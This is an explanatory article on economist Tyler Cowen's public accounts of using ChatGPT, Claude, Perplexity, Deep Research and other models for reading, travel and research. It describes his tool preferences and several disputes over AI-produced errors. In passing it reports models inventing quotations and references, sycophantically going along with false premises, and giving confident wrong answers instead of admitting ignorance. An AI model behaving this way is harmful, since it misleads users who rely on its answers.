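# Tyler Cowen's public accounts of using language models in his daily work

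## Who Tyler Cowen is and which models he has preferred

Tyler Cowen is an American economist who holds the Holbert L. Harris chair at George Mason University and helps to run the Mercatus Center, a research centre there. *Welcome to the author website of Professor Tyler Cowen* lists him as co-author, with his colleague Alex Tabarrok, of the economics blog Marginal Revolution, where he has written daily for more than twenty years. He also hosts an interview podcast, Conversations with Tyler, and has written nearly twenty books. He is a heavy user of language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and has often told readers and interviewers which ones he uses, what for, and how well they work.

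Cowen asks everyone a lot of questions. ChatGPT for Pros' *An "infovore" shares his chats*, a newsletter profile from 2026, reports that he reads two to three books a day, has visited roughly 105 countries, and has been to Mexico 33 times. An earlier magazine profile, which the Australian bank Westpac reprinted as *Tyler Cowen, the man who wants to know everything*, gives a first-hand account of him interrogating the people who came up to talk to him. One friend advised, "Treat Tyler like a really good GPT."

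Cowen acknowledges that he does not do technical work on AI. His interest came from chess. In the 1970s he saw people wheel the chess computer Belle into a tournament, and he was sceptical about where such machines would lead. Garry Kasparov's matches against IBM's Deep Blue helped to change his mind. He told David Perell (2025), in the episode *Tyler Cowen* of Perell's podcast How I Write, that he had learned as a young player that chess is mainly intuition, so he expected a machine that mastered it to get very good at many other things. He based his book *Average Is Over* (2013) on that expectation. He thinks his lack of technical training has helped him because it keeps his attention on what a system is good for.

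Cowen's accounts of his own use are scattered and mostly brief. His blog posts give verdicts in a few paragraphs. His interviews go into far more detail because the interviewer can ask what he typed and why. He has also written about AI in columns for The Free Press, an online news outlet, and appeared in promotional material from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The evidence in all of these is his own judgement of answers to his own questions, rather than results on a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks that researchers use to compare models.

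### The products and terms

A user gives a language model a prompt, meaning a question or instruction, and the model writes a reply. Sometimes the reply contains a hallucination, which is a false statement, quotation or source presented as fact. Reasoning models, which are important in Cowen's accounts, work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and o3 in 2025.

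On 5 December 2024 OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Pro, a $200-a-month subscription. Metz (2024) reported in *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT* that it gave unlimited access to the company's most powerful models. Its main attraction was o1 pro, a slower version of o1 that used more computation per answer. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches $200/Month ChatGPT Pro Plan* (2024) attributed the high price to that extra computation. In February 2025 OpenAI added Deep Research, a tool that searches the web for several minutes, then writes a long report with citations.

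Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok, and the Chinese company DeepSeek makes the models of the same name. Perplexity is a search service that answers in prose and links to its sources. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for it, but Cowen has called o3 AGI. "Generative book" is his own term for a book that comes with an AI system readers can question about it. Athenaeum Review's *Tyler Cowen* lists one of these, *The Marginal Revolution*, and repeats the suggestion that readers use an AI assistant alongside the text or instead of it.

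### His preferences from 2024 to 2026

Cowen was using ChatGPT and Perplexity side by side at the time of Every's interview *Economist Tyler Cowen on How ChatGPT Is Changing Your Job*, apparently from early 2024. He had been reading about the Byzantine empire and wanted to know the inflation rate under one of the emperors. ChatGPT gave him no clear answer, but Perplexity produced one in seconds, with sources from the journal archive JSTOR and from Reddit. His rule at the time was "Google is for links, AI is for learning, Perplexity is for references", and he said Perplexity sometimes had context that ChatGPT lacked because it was meant to tie its answers to sources. He thought highly enough of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to put it on the reading list for his class on the history of economic thought and require every student to pay the $20 a month.

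Cowen praised o1 for economics when it came out. In OpenAI's *Tyler Cowen* (2024), a page and video dated 12 September, he called it "really quite significant" that one could ask the model any economics question and get a good answer, though he qualified this with "as far as I can tell".

Cowen gave his strongest endorsement in February 2025, in the Marginal Revolution post *o1 pro*. He wrote that there was now "a single best model" for tough questions, and that he used o1 pro many times every day. He found it very difficult to think of an economics question it could not answer, and could think of one only by getting "very artificial". He also reported far fewer hallucinations than people were used to from other models. He said it was more open to dispute which model was the best and most creative writer or poet.

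That same month he talked with Perell, who had him go through the tools one at a time, and the result is the fullest list he has given. Perell published the conversation on 5 March.

| Tool | His use in early 2025 | His reasons and reservations |
|---|---|---|
| o1 pro | The one he used most, for questions of all kinds | Best for queries |
| Deep Research | Ten-page reports, occasionally, for teaching | More impressive than anything else available, but not practical for his routine |
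| Claude | Recommended for heavy use, no single task given | "The best writer"; thoughtful, philosophical, dreamy, versatile |
| DeepSeek | Vivid description and odd opinions | Less bland, better at poetry and emotion; hallucinates more, censors some topics, unsuited to research |
| Perplexity | Daily look-ups, citations for his columns | Up to date, with links he can click to check; had replaced most of his Google searches |
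| Gemini | Little | Often best for long documents, which he rarely handles |
| Grok | Recommended for checking posts on X | Quick |
| Meta's Llama models | Outside his regular routine | Likely to matter globally, so worth knowing about |

Several of these verdicts depend on the kind of work he does. He told Perell that his neglect of Gemini was not a criticism of it, and that a lawyer with thick case files should probably put it first. DeepSeek is on the list partly because of its faults. When he wanted a glorious description of eating mofongo, a Puerto Rican dish, he was happy to "bring on the hallucination", and he advised people to consult it about once a day so that they would not think of AI as bland. He jokingly called it "China boss" when he was open to a wacky answer and little was at stake. He also chose Claude for writing, a question the blog post had left open.

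Cowen's next clear change of preference came with GPT-5 in August 2025. In *GPT-5, a short and enthusiastic review*, a Marginal Revolution post of under two hundred words, he wrote that the model did "much better than o3" on the topics that interested him, was very fast even on complex queries, and wrote much better. He liked its sense of what he might want to ask next and its habit of offering a chart or diagram at a good moment. His examples were the Irish coinage disputes of 1724, in which Jonathan Swift took part, the historical roots of different kinds of Buddhism, and the cuisine of northern Ghana, on which he found it very accurate. He called it the best learning tool he had. He compared GPT-5 only with o3, an older OpenAI model, and not with Claude, Gemini or the slower and more expensive o1 pro, which he had ranked first six months before.

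Cowen kept discussing new models after that, but his traceable rankings end there. In *An AI Breakthrough that Will Go Down in History*, a Free Press column of 8 February, Cowen (2026) welcomed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out on the same day. He was excited that AI had done much of the programming behind them, and he treated the two releases as a single event. Later that month, on the economist Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk (2026), he said he would vote for Claude or GPT over most current political leaders (the automatic transcript renders "Claude" as "CLAW"). He also said colleges should teach the skill of knowing which advanced model to ask, but he didn't name one.

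The profile in ChatGPT for Pros, apparently from June 2026, is the latest detailed account of his use. It consists of ten prompts, each with his comment on why the chat was valuable, ranging from a critique of a 1978 macroeconomics paper to advice on how to listen to Sibelius's Seventh Symphony, for which he found the Pro model "especially strong". He said that for many of his purposes ChatGPT Pro was approaching "the pocket-calculator level" of reliability. The profile names no model version. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro that April (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026), so he may have meant one of those, or his experience of several versions together. He also said that his web searches had gone "way down" because a model could often do the job, whereas in 2025 he had credited Perplexity for that. He may still have been using Perplexity every day, and Claude too, which a newsletter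 about ChatGPT would be unlikely to mention.

Newer models have since overtaken everything he is known to have ranked. The review *Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Capabilities* describes the leading releases of September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, as excellent. Marginal Revolution covered Astra that October in a post by Cowen's co-author, *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026), which relayed a benchmark result of 98% on fifty unpublished problems in theoretical physics, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Cowen writes so often that he may well have given a passing opinion of Astra or Fable somewhere, but no considered comparison of either with its rivals has surfaced.

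### What he looks for in a model

Cowen mostly judges a model by whether it can answer hard questions that interest him, in fields where he can tell a good answer from a merely plausible one. In economics, this test soon stopped distinguishing between models. He said in September 2024 that o1 had a good answer to any economics question, as far as he could tell, and in February 2025 he said almost the same of o1 pro. If both remarks are right, he could not use ordinary economics questions to tell how much better o1 pro was. His preference for it must rest on something else, perhaps its depth, fewer mistakes, or the artificial questions he had to invent to stump it.

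Cowen seems to have cared less about speed than most people do, at least before GPT-5. Perell found that o1 pro took two to four minutes to reply. Cowen said his own waits were about a minute, guessed that his questions were simpler, and said he enjoyed the suspense. While he waited, he answered email or went back to his book. Perell had emailed him at 10:18 the previous evening and had an answer at 10:19, and Cowen supposed he had been waiting for o1 pro at the time. But when GPT-5 came out, he listed its speed among its main merits. That speed suits a user who wants to "just keep on asking it", as he put it in the Marginal Revolution review.

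Cowen has been consistent about price. In his Marginal Revolution post on o1 pro, he defends $200 a month as a fair price for talking to "the smartest entity yet devised", and he was amazed that so few people would pay it even for a month's trial. He told Perell that it was a good investment for anyone except those who were very poor and without prospects. That is $2,400 a year, ten times what he had asked his students to spend, and the benefit depends on how many hard questions a person has, of which Cowen has an unusual number. He acknowledged that his advice might become outdated. Free models would catch up with the one he was paying for, a better paid one would appear, and at some point, maybe in four and a half years, the free version might be good enough for most purposes. The $200 tier was still on sale in late 2026, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) called it "Pro 200"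 and announced larger allowances for some of its subscribers.

### His ties to the companies

Cowen has dealings with two of the companies whose products he recommends. He wrote in his GPT-5 review that he had early access to the model. He probably had early access to o1 too, since OpenAI published his testimonial on the day it introduced that model to the public. The ChatGPT Pro newsletter also appears to be OpenAI's own. Reletter's *ChatGPT for Pros*, a newsletter directory entry, lists the job title of one of the newsletter's writers as "Community at OpenAI", and an earlier issue announces that "we recently launched" an OpenAI image model. The company collects this kind of material through a form, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pro*, which asks subscribers for chats that have been especially valuable to them, so ten chats in that format will all be successes, whoever the subscriber is.

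In his February 2026 column, Cowen disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He did not mention pay or give a starting date, so it is unclear whether he had already joined when he called Claude the best writer a year earlier. The o1 testimonial, the GPT-5 review and the newsletter profile do not mention payment either, but that is not evidence that anyone paid him.

A company can also influence what people read about its products without paying anyone. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, complained that "enthusiasts got an advance look; skeptics did not", which he called sound marketing that often turns out to mislead. He did not mention Cowen, but the description fits the GPT-5 review well enough. Even sincere enthusiasts can leave readers with a lopsided first impression if the company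 chose who would write early. However, Cowen has never recommended only one company's products. In early 2025 he rated a model from one of OpenAI's rivals best for writing and used another rival's for daily fact-finding. He also said he did not use Deep Research much, though he admired it more than any other product.

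## Asking questions while reading, travelling and looking at art

Many of the questions Cowen describes asking are short and about something he is reading or looking at. He explained his method for books in a December 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *How to read a book using o1*. Without uploading the book, the reader asks the model a plain question about anything unfamiliar they come across, then asks whatever the answer makes them wonder about next.

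Cowen's reason for not uploading anything is that the model, which he calls "the Great Cosmic Mind", is smarter than most of the books that would fit into its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The advice also makes practical sense when a history book mentions an event in passing, because the explanation is usually in other books and uploading this one adds little. But if the question is about what the author argues in chapter four, a model that has never seen the chapter may guess, especially if the book is new or obscure. Cowen does attach a document when he wants to discuss it directly, as he did with a 1978 paper by the economist Robert Barro.

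### The Morley reforms

Cowen gave the example of a book on Indian history that mentioned the Morley reforms of 1909. He did not know what those were, so he typed, "What were the Morley reforms done by the British in India in 1909?" He thought the answer was very good and then asked, "did those apply to all of India?"

Historians usually call these the Morley–Minto reforms, after John Morley, the British minister responsible for India, and Lord Minto, the viceroy. They enlarged the colony's legislative councils, opened some of the seats to election and gave Muslims separate electorates. Cowen could have found this in an encyclopedia. His follow-up question is more interesting, because "India" was ambiguous in 1909. The reforms covered the provinces under direct British rule but not the princely states, which had their own rulers and took up roughly two-fifths of the subcontinent. A reader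 could easily misunderstand this, and few would have gone to a library to check.

Neither prompt uses any special technique. The first gives only half the name of the reforms, but the place, the date and the government involved are enough to identify them. Cowen had recommended wording prompts more carefully in his interview with Every, apparently earlier that year. He said that "What is inflation?" would get an answer no better than Wikipedia's, whereas adding "Answer as would Milton Friedman" would point the model towards smarter material. Perhaps o1 needed less such guidance, or perhaps a question about a particular law in a particular year is already specific enough.

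Cowen had just admitted to knowing nothing about the subject, so it is hard to say how he knew that the answer was very good. He could tell whether it was clear and whether it made sense of the passage he was reading. He could also partly check it against the rest of the book, because an answer that contradicted later pages would have looked odd. But he would probably have missed a wrong detail on a point that the book didn't cover.

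### Learning to ask

Cowen writes twice in the same post that "the core intuition is simply that you should be asking more questions." He thinks most people have not yet absorbed this emotionally. He calls the change "one of the biggest revolutions in reading, ever" and expects authors to start writing with this sort of dialogue in mind, as he has done with his generative books.

He doesn't explain why people ask so little, but habit is a likely reason. Looking something up used to take long enough that readers learned to skip unfamiliar names. A model answers in seconds, but people who grew up before such tools still behave as if looking things up were slow. An economist might add that the ability to think of a good question becomes more valuable when answers are easy to get.

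Cowen and Russ Roberts discussed what makes a good question on EconTalk in February 2026, using Homer's *Odyssey* as an example. Roberts had found it most useful to ask for a list of the characters, with their main traits and the page where each first appears in his translation. He expected everyone to work out that kind of prompt within a year or two. Cowen agreed that prompting technique would matter less over time, but he called teaching people to ask better questions "an unending task". He would ask whether the poem was an oral composition, how it was passed down, what role oxen played in the economies of the time, what people used for money, and whether any of the events happened.

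Roberts's list helps a reader follow the story, while Cowen's questions are about the world that produced it. His questions about oxen and money are connected, because Homer's characters measure value in cattle. Odysseus's father, for example, buys the slave Eurycleia for the worth of twenty oxen. Anyone who asks about both oxen and money will learn this, but a student who assumes that the characters used coins has no reason to ask about either.

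Cowen's advice is hard to follow because good questions tend to come from people who already know a lot. He more or less conceded this when he told Roberts that such questions may seem trivial to someone who knows ancient history and has recorded over a thousand podcast episodes. Roberts suggested asking the AI which questions are good ones. Cowen thought this needed more structure, because the user has to say what the questions are for and know how to follow up. An archaeology class would want different questions about the *Odyssey* from a literature class, and he wasn't sure that he or Roberts would have the best ones. He believes people can learn the skill by practising with the models. His own case is weak evidence for that, since he had been reading for decades and interviewing people for years before he had a model to practise on.

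The journalist Timothy B. Lee says that thinking language models take no skill to use is like thinking managers have nothing to learn because their employees will do whatever they are told. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the comparison on his blog.

### Travel, museums and music

Cowen told Every that he used ChatGPT on his laptop for academic matters such as obscure history. On his phone, he used it as a "universal translator" in Tokyo, to get advice on local food in Paraguay, and to identify birds and plants in Honduras.

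The 2026 profile in ChatGPT for Pros gives Cowen's travel and arts prompts in full. He described the piece as his own work "in conjunction with OpenAI" when he linked to it from his blog. The prompts are longer than the Morley questions, and in most of them he tells the model something about himself or where to look.

For a trip to northern Ghana, Cowen asked whether a five-day itinerary could include an arts centre, a very famous mosque and some large mammals, and how he would get from one place to the next. "This is what we did, and it was wonderful," he reported. The trip was apparently the one described in *Northern Ghana travel notes* (Marginal Revolution, August 2025), which praises the art galleries and a lodge from which guests can sometimes watch elephants drinking. Following the plan for five days was a serious test of its routes and timings, but the trip's success may not be due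 to the model alone, because Cowen had also asked Marginal Revolution readers for ideas about the region.

While staying at the Hotel Unique in São Paulo, Cowen asked a model how safe the neighbourhood was and whether he could walk around it, including at night. He also told it to check reports from local media, which he considers "a useful tweak for many kinds of requests". The instruction makes sense in São Paulo because the city's newspapers are in Portuguese and its residents, he found, seldom speak good English. A visitor searching in English would mostly find pages for tourists, but Cowen could write the prompt in English and have the model read the Portuguese sources. Writing in English also fits advice from Ross Borden, whose company runs a travel chatbot. Borden told National Geographic that travellers should ask in their native language, because accurate grammar and spelling help.

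Marginal Revolution's *Sao Paulo notes* (2026) calls the hotel's location perfect and says the city's murder rate has plummeted. Three pleasant days, however, are weak evidence that the model's risk assessment was correct. A visitor with a 1% chance of being robbed each day would still have a 97% chance of not being robbed in three days.

At the Detroit Institute of Arts, Cowen asked a language model which pictures to look for and what context would help him view them. He went twice in three days and said he would second the advice. His verdict here is better informed than the one on São Paulo, because he collects art and could compare the model's choices with the other pictures there.

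His Paris prompt gave the dates of his stay, 27 June to 2 July, and asked, "What are the concerts that Tyler Cowen might want to see?" He mentioned classical, jazz and world music and told the model to feel free to be eclectic. He bought tickets for two of its suggestions, one classical and one of Algerian rai. In June 2025, according to Marginal Revolution's *My Paris delta* (2025), he also went to hear an Indian performer there because o3 had recommended it. He could use his name in the prompt where most people would have to describe their tastes. He thinks AI systems know him better than almost any human being does, because so much of his writing and so many of his podcast conversations are online.

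Cowen asked a model what to listen for in Sibelius's Seventh Symphony, which he called a somewhat difficult work, and which recordings to get. He told the model to assume "some musical sophistication" but said he was not a professional. Without that sentence, the answer might have been too basic, such as an introduction to the orchestra, or too technical, such as a harmonic analysis.

### Which mistakes a traveller or reader would notice

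In his Ghana prompt, Cowen asked about "an arts center called Tamale", but Tamale is the country's third-largest city, and the galleries he later admired are at Red Clay, on its edge. A good answer would correct the mistake. A more compliant one might send the traveller looking for a building that does not exist, or apply facts about the city to the galleries. In *The Overconfident Intern in the Classroom*, the education researcher Punya Mishra (2026) likens generative AI to an intern who is smart but also "sycophantic" and "overconfident". Such an intern would be slow to point out the mistake. Cowen discovered it when he visited, if not before, but a reader whose question about the thirteenth century rests on a false premise may never discover the error.

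Travellers discover many errors, though often too late. Cowen noted in 2025 that visitors can walk straight into the convent of San Esteban in Salamanca, except between two and four, when the guards are off. Anyone whose model gave old opening hours would learn the right ones at the door. Travellers can also notice bad planning. Bryant University has published the story of a traveller whom a chatbot advised to get a coffee after landing in Paris and then go to the Louvre, a poor plan after a night on a plane. Some decisions include a check. Cowen, for example, could hardly have bought a ticket for a concert that a model had made up.

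Most errors that stay hidden are ones that stop people from doing something. Artificial Corner warns that ChatGPT can invent road closures, and recommends checking Google Maps or the official park site. A driver who believes in the closure takes another road and never learns that the first one was open. Similarly, Cowen would not have known if the model had left out a concert, or a painting in Detroit that he also overlooked. Some errors come from the web. For example, Cowen thought the Larabanga mosque in Ghana looked newer than internet sources claim. Nobody can date a mosque by looking at it, but a model that drew on those sources would probably repeat their claim even if it were wrong.

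With music and books, how easily a mistake can be caught depends on the claim. Sibelius's Seventh has a broad trombone theme that returns twice, so a listener can check by ear whether the model described it properly. A made-up story about how Sibelius came to write it would be much harder to catch. The tone of an answer doesn't help, because models give helpful answers and make things up "with the same assurance", as the software author Martin Fowler (2026) complains in *I don't like LLMs*. In *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worried about how often o3 hallucinated. He trusted himself to handle it in his own kind of work, and otherwise would have had Gemini or Claude check the answers. That precaution makes sense for questions like the Morley one, where nothing in the reader's day will expose a mistake.

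### Why he does not use them more

In his 15 October 2026 post *Why I do not use LLMs more*, Cowen says the models "keep on sending me away". They match him to books and music so well that he goes off to read and listen, and he also mentions travel. "The LLMs are amazing, but the world is awesome too!" he writes. He has so many unplayed CDs that he won't need to ask about music for some time. He suggests that sending people away might limit market demand for the models, and that those who expect LLMs to impoverish us intellectually often miss the point.

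Most of the prompts in the profile fit this description. They lead to a museum, a concert or a park with elephants, and in one Cowen asked for good things to read on how baseball coaches have produced so many pitchers who can throw at 98 to 100 miles per hour. But the pile of CDs reflects his own habits, since he was buying music long before he could ask a model about it, and someone with less appetite for books might read the model's summary and stop there.

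Cowen (2026) compares a language model to a "magic genie" in *AI is about to expose you*, a Free Press column that he excerpted on 1 December, and says that people's wishes reveal what they care about. The curious friends ask about the history of the place they are walking through or the style of the buildings in front of them. Others keep running his statements through an AI to prove him wrong. The lazy ones use it for homework, or for problems they ought to think about first, and often don't check the answers. He finds the results "pretty heartening" for most of his friends, who are unlikely to be typical.

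The column treats laziness as something AI reveals, but those who worry about impoverishment think AI can also cause it. In *My relationship with AI is changing* (2026), the data science blogger Stephen Turner relays an account from David Dewhurst, a programme manager at the American defence research agency DARPA, who describes watching capable people he respects lose their creativity as they present AI-generated content as original work. This is one man's impression, and it concerns people who have AI produce their work, whereas Cowen mostly asks it for information. Even some firm critics accept that use. In *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive* (2026), Erich Grunewald argues that writing is an essential part of thinking, but he is content for people to use AI to search for information.

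Roberts's objection on EconTalk bears more directly on Cowen's own habits. Roberts is president of Shalem College in Israel, where students struggle through great books together, and some of them read the *Iliad* after coming home from a war. He doubts that a long conversation with a machine could give them the same wisdom. Cowen replied that students could use AI in groups where the subject called for it, and challenged Roberts to let each student try one AI-taught class and see how they liked it. The trial would show what students prefer, but they might well prefer an easier course and learn less from it.

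Whether a reader loses anything by asking a model depends largely on what he would have done otherwise. Cowen lost nothing by asking about the Morley reforms at once, because he could not have worked out the answer by thinking and would probably have read on without knowing. A student who asks what the *Iliad* says about vengeance before trying to decide for himself skips the thinking that Roberts values. Cowen's Sibelius prompt falls between the two. He asked what to listen for before he listened, so the answer influenced what he heard, but he also drew on a lifetime of listening to other music.

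## Commissioning research, checking it and writing without AI

Cowen also has language models write whole research papers for him. In *Deep Research*, a February 2025 post on Marginal Revolution, he said the tool of that name had written him a number of ten-page papers, "each of them outstanding". He compared them to what a good PhD-level research assistant might produce in a week or two, maybe more, but Deep Research took only five or six minutes. It didn't seem to him to make errors, which he credited to o3, the reasoning model it ran on. He saw no signs of originality.

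His example was a paper on David Ricardo, the early nineteenth-century English economist. Ricardo's theory of rent holds that as a population grows, farmers move onto worse land, the price of grain rises to cover their higher costs, and the owners of better land collect the difference. Cowen asked for ten pages explaining the theory and how it fits into Ricardo's broader theory of distribution, or how landlords, workers and capitalists divide what a country produces. The paper came out a little long, which he called his own fault. He compared it with several other sources online, thought it was better, and used it in his class on the history of economic thought.

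Cowen is a good judge of such a paper because he teaches the subject. But economists have been explaining Ricardo for two centuries, so the tool had many explanations to draw on. It is also easier to improve on the other explanations online than on the best textbook.

A week or two of full-time work is 40 to 80 hours, which makes Deep Research roughly 400 to 960 times as fast as the assistant. Cowen thought his $200 subscription included about 100 queries a month, or $2 a report for someone who used them all. Willison (2025) reports that the allowance was 120 by 25 February, which lowers that to about $1.67. These speed and price estimates exclude the time a person spends checking the report. If checking took two hours, Deep Research would be only about 19 to 38 times as fast, though a careful professor would check the assistant's work too.

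Other people who tested the tool found errors. FutureSearch asked it for the size of the 2023 world market for alternative meat. It gave $7.2 billion, from a poor source, although it had also found the authoritative report, which gives $6.4 billion. Another test required a table matching the security company Check Point's products to types of cyberattack. The table covered 34 of 45 possible products, and 118 of its 170 cells were correct. Willison thought users could catch most hallucinations by following the references, but could not easily spot what a report had left out. Cowen would probably have noticed a missing piece of Ricardo's theory, but someone new to cybersecurity would have no reason to suspect that eleven products were missing.

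By 2026 researchers were using AI agents to produce original economics papers. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, passed on unfavorable results from The Economist. David Yanagizawa-Drott and Olaf Willner had used an AI verifier to check 1,000 papers from one such project, APE. Every paper contained errors, and 842 had at least one severe error, in some cases enough to invalidate the main result.

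### Criticising a paper

One of the ten prompts in Cowen's ChatGPT for Pros profile came with a 1978 paper by Robert Barro on unanticipated money shocks. Barro divided growth in the American money supply into a part people could have predicted and a part that surprised them, and argued that only the surprises affected output. Cowen asked the model for "a detailed critique" using all its economic and econometric expertise. He said the answer helped him see why he should not believe the paper's main result at all.

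A reader who commented on the profile at ChatGPT Pro called this bad prompting because it nudges the model away from a fair evaluation, unless Cowen accepts that and can recognise contrived criticisms. He can probably recognise them in macroeconomics. He may also be right about Barro, since economists have argued over that result for decades and a model could draw on the whole debate. In the early 1980s, for example, Frederic Mishkin found that predictable money growth also mattered once he allowed for longer delays.

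Still, a long list of faults is weak evidence that a paper is wrong. The Economist article that Cowen excerpted described an exercise with Refine, a company that uses AI to check research. Refine reviewed 100 papers chosen at random from those the top five economics journals accepted in the first nine months of 2026. It flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

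A more balanced prompt would ask for the case on both sides and for a judgement of how much each objection matters:

> I've attached Robert Barro's 1978 paper on unanticipated money shocks. State its main result and the best evidence for it. Give the most serious objections and the best reply to each. Which objections could overturn the result, and which would only qualify it? What have later studies found, and how confident should an economist be in the result today?

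Cowen could also have opened a new chat and asked for a detailed defence of the paper. If he had found the defence equally persuasive, he would have had reason to distrust both answers.

### Two arguments about foreign aid

In February 2025, while the Trump administration was dismantling the foreign aid agency USAID, Cowen asked Deep Research for the best sources on its costs and benefits. He wanted five to ten pages with full citations and an assessment "in net cost-benefit terms", and told the tool to look past the rhetoric on both sides. Its answer was that the benefits outweighed the costs on the whole, with important qualifications.

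In Marginal Revolution's *Deep Research considers the costs and benefits of US AID* (2025), he linked to this report alongside work by others, including the economist Michael Kremer and the political scientist Ken Opalo. He himself thought USAID appeared to pass a cost-benefit test but needed a housecleaning. He would have kept the public health programmes and got rid of nearly all the consultants.

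The economist David Henderson, writing at Econlib, found the report somewhat one-sided. It tended to describe a charge against USAID vaguely and then say that things were improving. It did not mention the possibility that American money had helped to overthrow governments, and it left out some of the misspending that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, had publicised. Henderson suspected that the prompt's instruction to avoid rhetoric might have led the tool to exclude any critic who argued with passion. He gave Cowen credit for including other sources.

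Daniel Kuehn, a reader, replied that leaving out a claim is not an error if the claim is unreliable. One of DOGE's examples, a grant for an opera in Colombia, came from the State Department, not USAID. Kuehn was right to ask for an actual mistake, but readers could not tell from the finished report whether the tool had considered and rejected DOGE's claims or had never found them. Cowen could have asked the tool to list the main accusations it had rejected, with reasons.

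Cowen got into more trouble in May with a Marginal Revolution post, *The allocation of US AID funds* (2025). He said he had tried to use o3 to fact-check Secretary of State Marco Rubio's claim that only 12 cents of each USAID dollar reached recipients and that NGOs pocketed the rest. According to the answer he quoted, before 2017 USAID had usually channelled 75–90% of its money through NGOs, contractors and international agencies. Cowen acknowledged that not all of this was waste, but wrote that "something seems badly off here".

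The blogger Scott Alexander responded furiously in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra MR On Charity Regrants*, pointing out that money passing through a charity is different from money the charity pockets, since USAID worked by funding other organisations. To match Cowen's source, he also used o3, and reported that these charities took about 30% in overhead. He also cited o3's estimate that overhead would take about 40% of a federal research grant to Cowen's own Mercatus Center. Cowen called that "wildly off" in Marginal Revolution's *So many mistakes* (2025). He wrote that Mercatus did not seek federal research money and that, if it did, the overhead going to the university would be zero. He also denied endorsing Rubio's claim, since he had written "channelled" and not "pocketed".

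Alexander then checked the accounts of Catholic Relief Services, USAID's biggest partner charity. He found that the 30% was a rate charities negotiate with the government, much higher than the share they spend on administration. For Catholic Relief Services, the negotiated rate was 27% and administration was 6.3% of spending. It passed about a fifth of its money to other groups, so even if they spent a similar share on administration, the total would be only about 7.2%. Alexander admitted at Astral Codex Ten that he had got this "extremely wrong". In *Scott Alexander replies*, Cowen (2025) conceded that one of his own sentences was not clear enough when read by itself.

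Cowen's percentage was roughly right, and Alexander's 30% was a real accounting rate, but neither number measured waste. Hallucination was therefore not the main problem for either of them, and checking that the sources existed would not have helped. Cowen had quoted the necessary warning in February from Opalo, who wrote that the 89% of American aid not going directly to foreign organisations was not all skimmed off, although overhead took too much of it.

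### False quotations and missing references

The best-known mistake that people attribute to Cowen's use of AI dates from February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out. In a blog post, he presented the philosopher Francis Bacon as an important critic of the printing press, with long quotations from *The Advancement of Learning* (1605) that included chapter and section numbers. *A note about Francis Bacon, and the ChatGPT engine* (Ingram, 2023) reported that one of the passages could be found only on Cowen's blog. The passage contained the stray words "please say more", which Ingram took for an instruction to ChatGPT to keep writing.

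In *Just Because ChatBots Can't Think Doesn't Mean They Can't Lie*, Bustillos (2023) compared the quotations with Bacon's book and found they were fake. She had needed less than two minutes to open the original text online. By then Google was showing Cowen's post to people who searched for criticism of the printing press, and a writer at ACSH, an American science advocacy group, had repeated one of the quotations.

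Cowen removed the post without explanation and had not answered Bustillos's questions when her article went to press. Marcus, in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, treats it as settled that ChatGPT made up the quotation, citing the Telegraph columnist Andrew Orlowski. This is very likely, because the stray words suggest a chatbot and ChatGPT readily invented more Bacon quotations when Bustillos tried it. But Cowen does not seem to have confirmed it, and Ingram wondered at the time whether the post was an elaborate satire.

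Cowen fared rather better in a similar dispute in 2025. He wrote that Berthold Lasker, brother of the chess champion Emanuel, had developed "Fischer Random" chess, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions, in the 1880s. He linked to an o3 answer. The blogger David Barry found that the answer cited nonexistent references, and accused Cowen of spreading a hallucination. Mann (2025) repeated the accusation in *Spreading misinformation by trusting ChatGPT*. Cowen replied that the third volume of a Lasker biography confirmed the story, and that he had a copy at home.

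Barry got hold of the book and took back much of what he had said. In *Partial retraction of 'Misinformation on Marginal Revolution'*, pappubahry reports that, according to the book, Berthold had championed shuffled pieces in Berlin in the 1880s, though the idea was older. Barry still thought it was bad practice to link to an error-filled answer and leave out the historians who had done the work. Cowen's claim was nearly right, but readers who checked his link would have found worse evidence than Cowen had.

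Experienced writers have continued to mistake invented quotations for real ones. Peter Vandermeersch, a journalism fellow at the European publisher Mediahuis, temporarily lost that position over his newsletter. According to Columbia Journalism Review, 15 of its 53 posts contained quotations that AI or a person had made up.

### How reliable the models are

Cowen has repeatedly said that new models hallucinate less. He said so of o1 pro, and again in June 2025 of o3-pro, a slower version of o3, which he said "hallucinates far less than other models". Test results are more mixed. On PersonQA, OpenAI's benchmark of questions about people, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time and the older o1 16%, as Slashdot reported. Deep Research could look facts up on the web, so these rates do not apply to it directly, but they make it doubtful that o3 itself was the reason Cowen saw no errors.

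*o3 Turns Pro* set Tyler Cowen's praise of o3-pro against a benchmark of confabulations, or hallucinations, where the model scored barely better than o3. The review guessed that o3-pro hallucinated modestly less in practice, partly because it was more likely to know or find the right answer, and considered this especially relevant to Cowen's observations. This seems plausible, because an economist will see fewer made-up answers from a model that knows more economics, even if it still makes things up whenever it doesn't know the answer.

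The same distinction matters for Cowen's 2026 remark that ChatGPT Pro was approaching "the pocket-calculator level" of reliability for many of his purposes. A pocket calculator displays an error message when it cannot give an answer, as when it is asked to divide by zero. A language model can give a wrong answer instead, and AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge, measures how often a model does this when it could have admitted that it did not know. GPT-5.5 did so on 86% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. At that rate, if it got 90 questions out of 100 right, it would give about nine wrong answers and admit ignorance about once.

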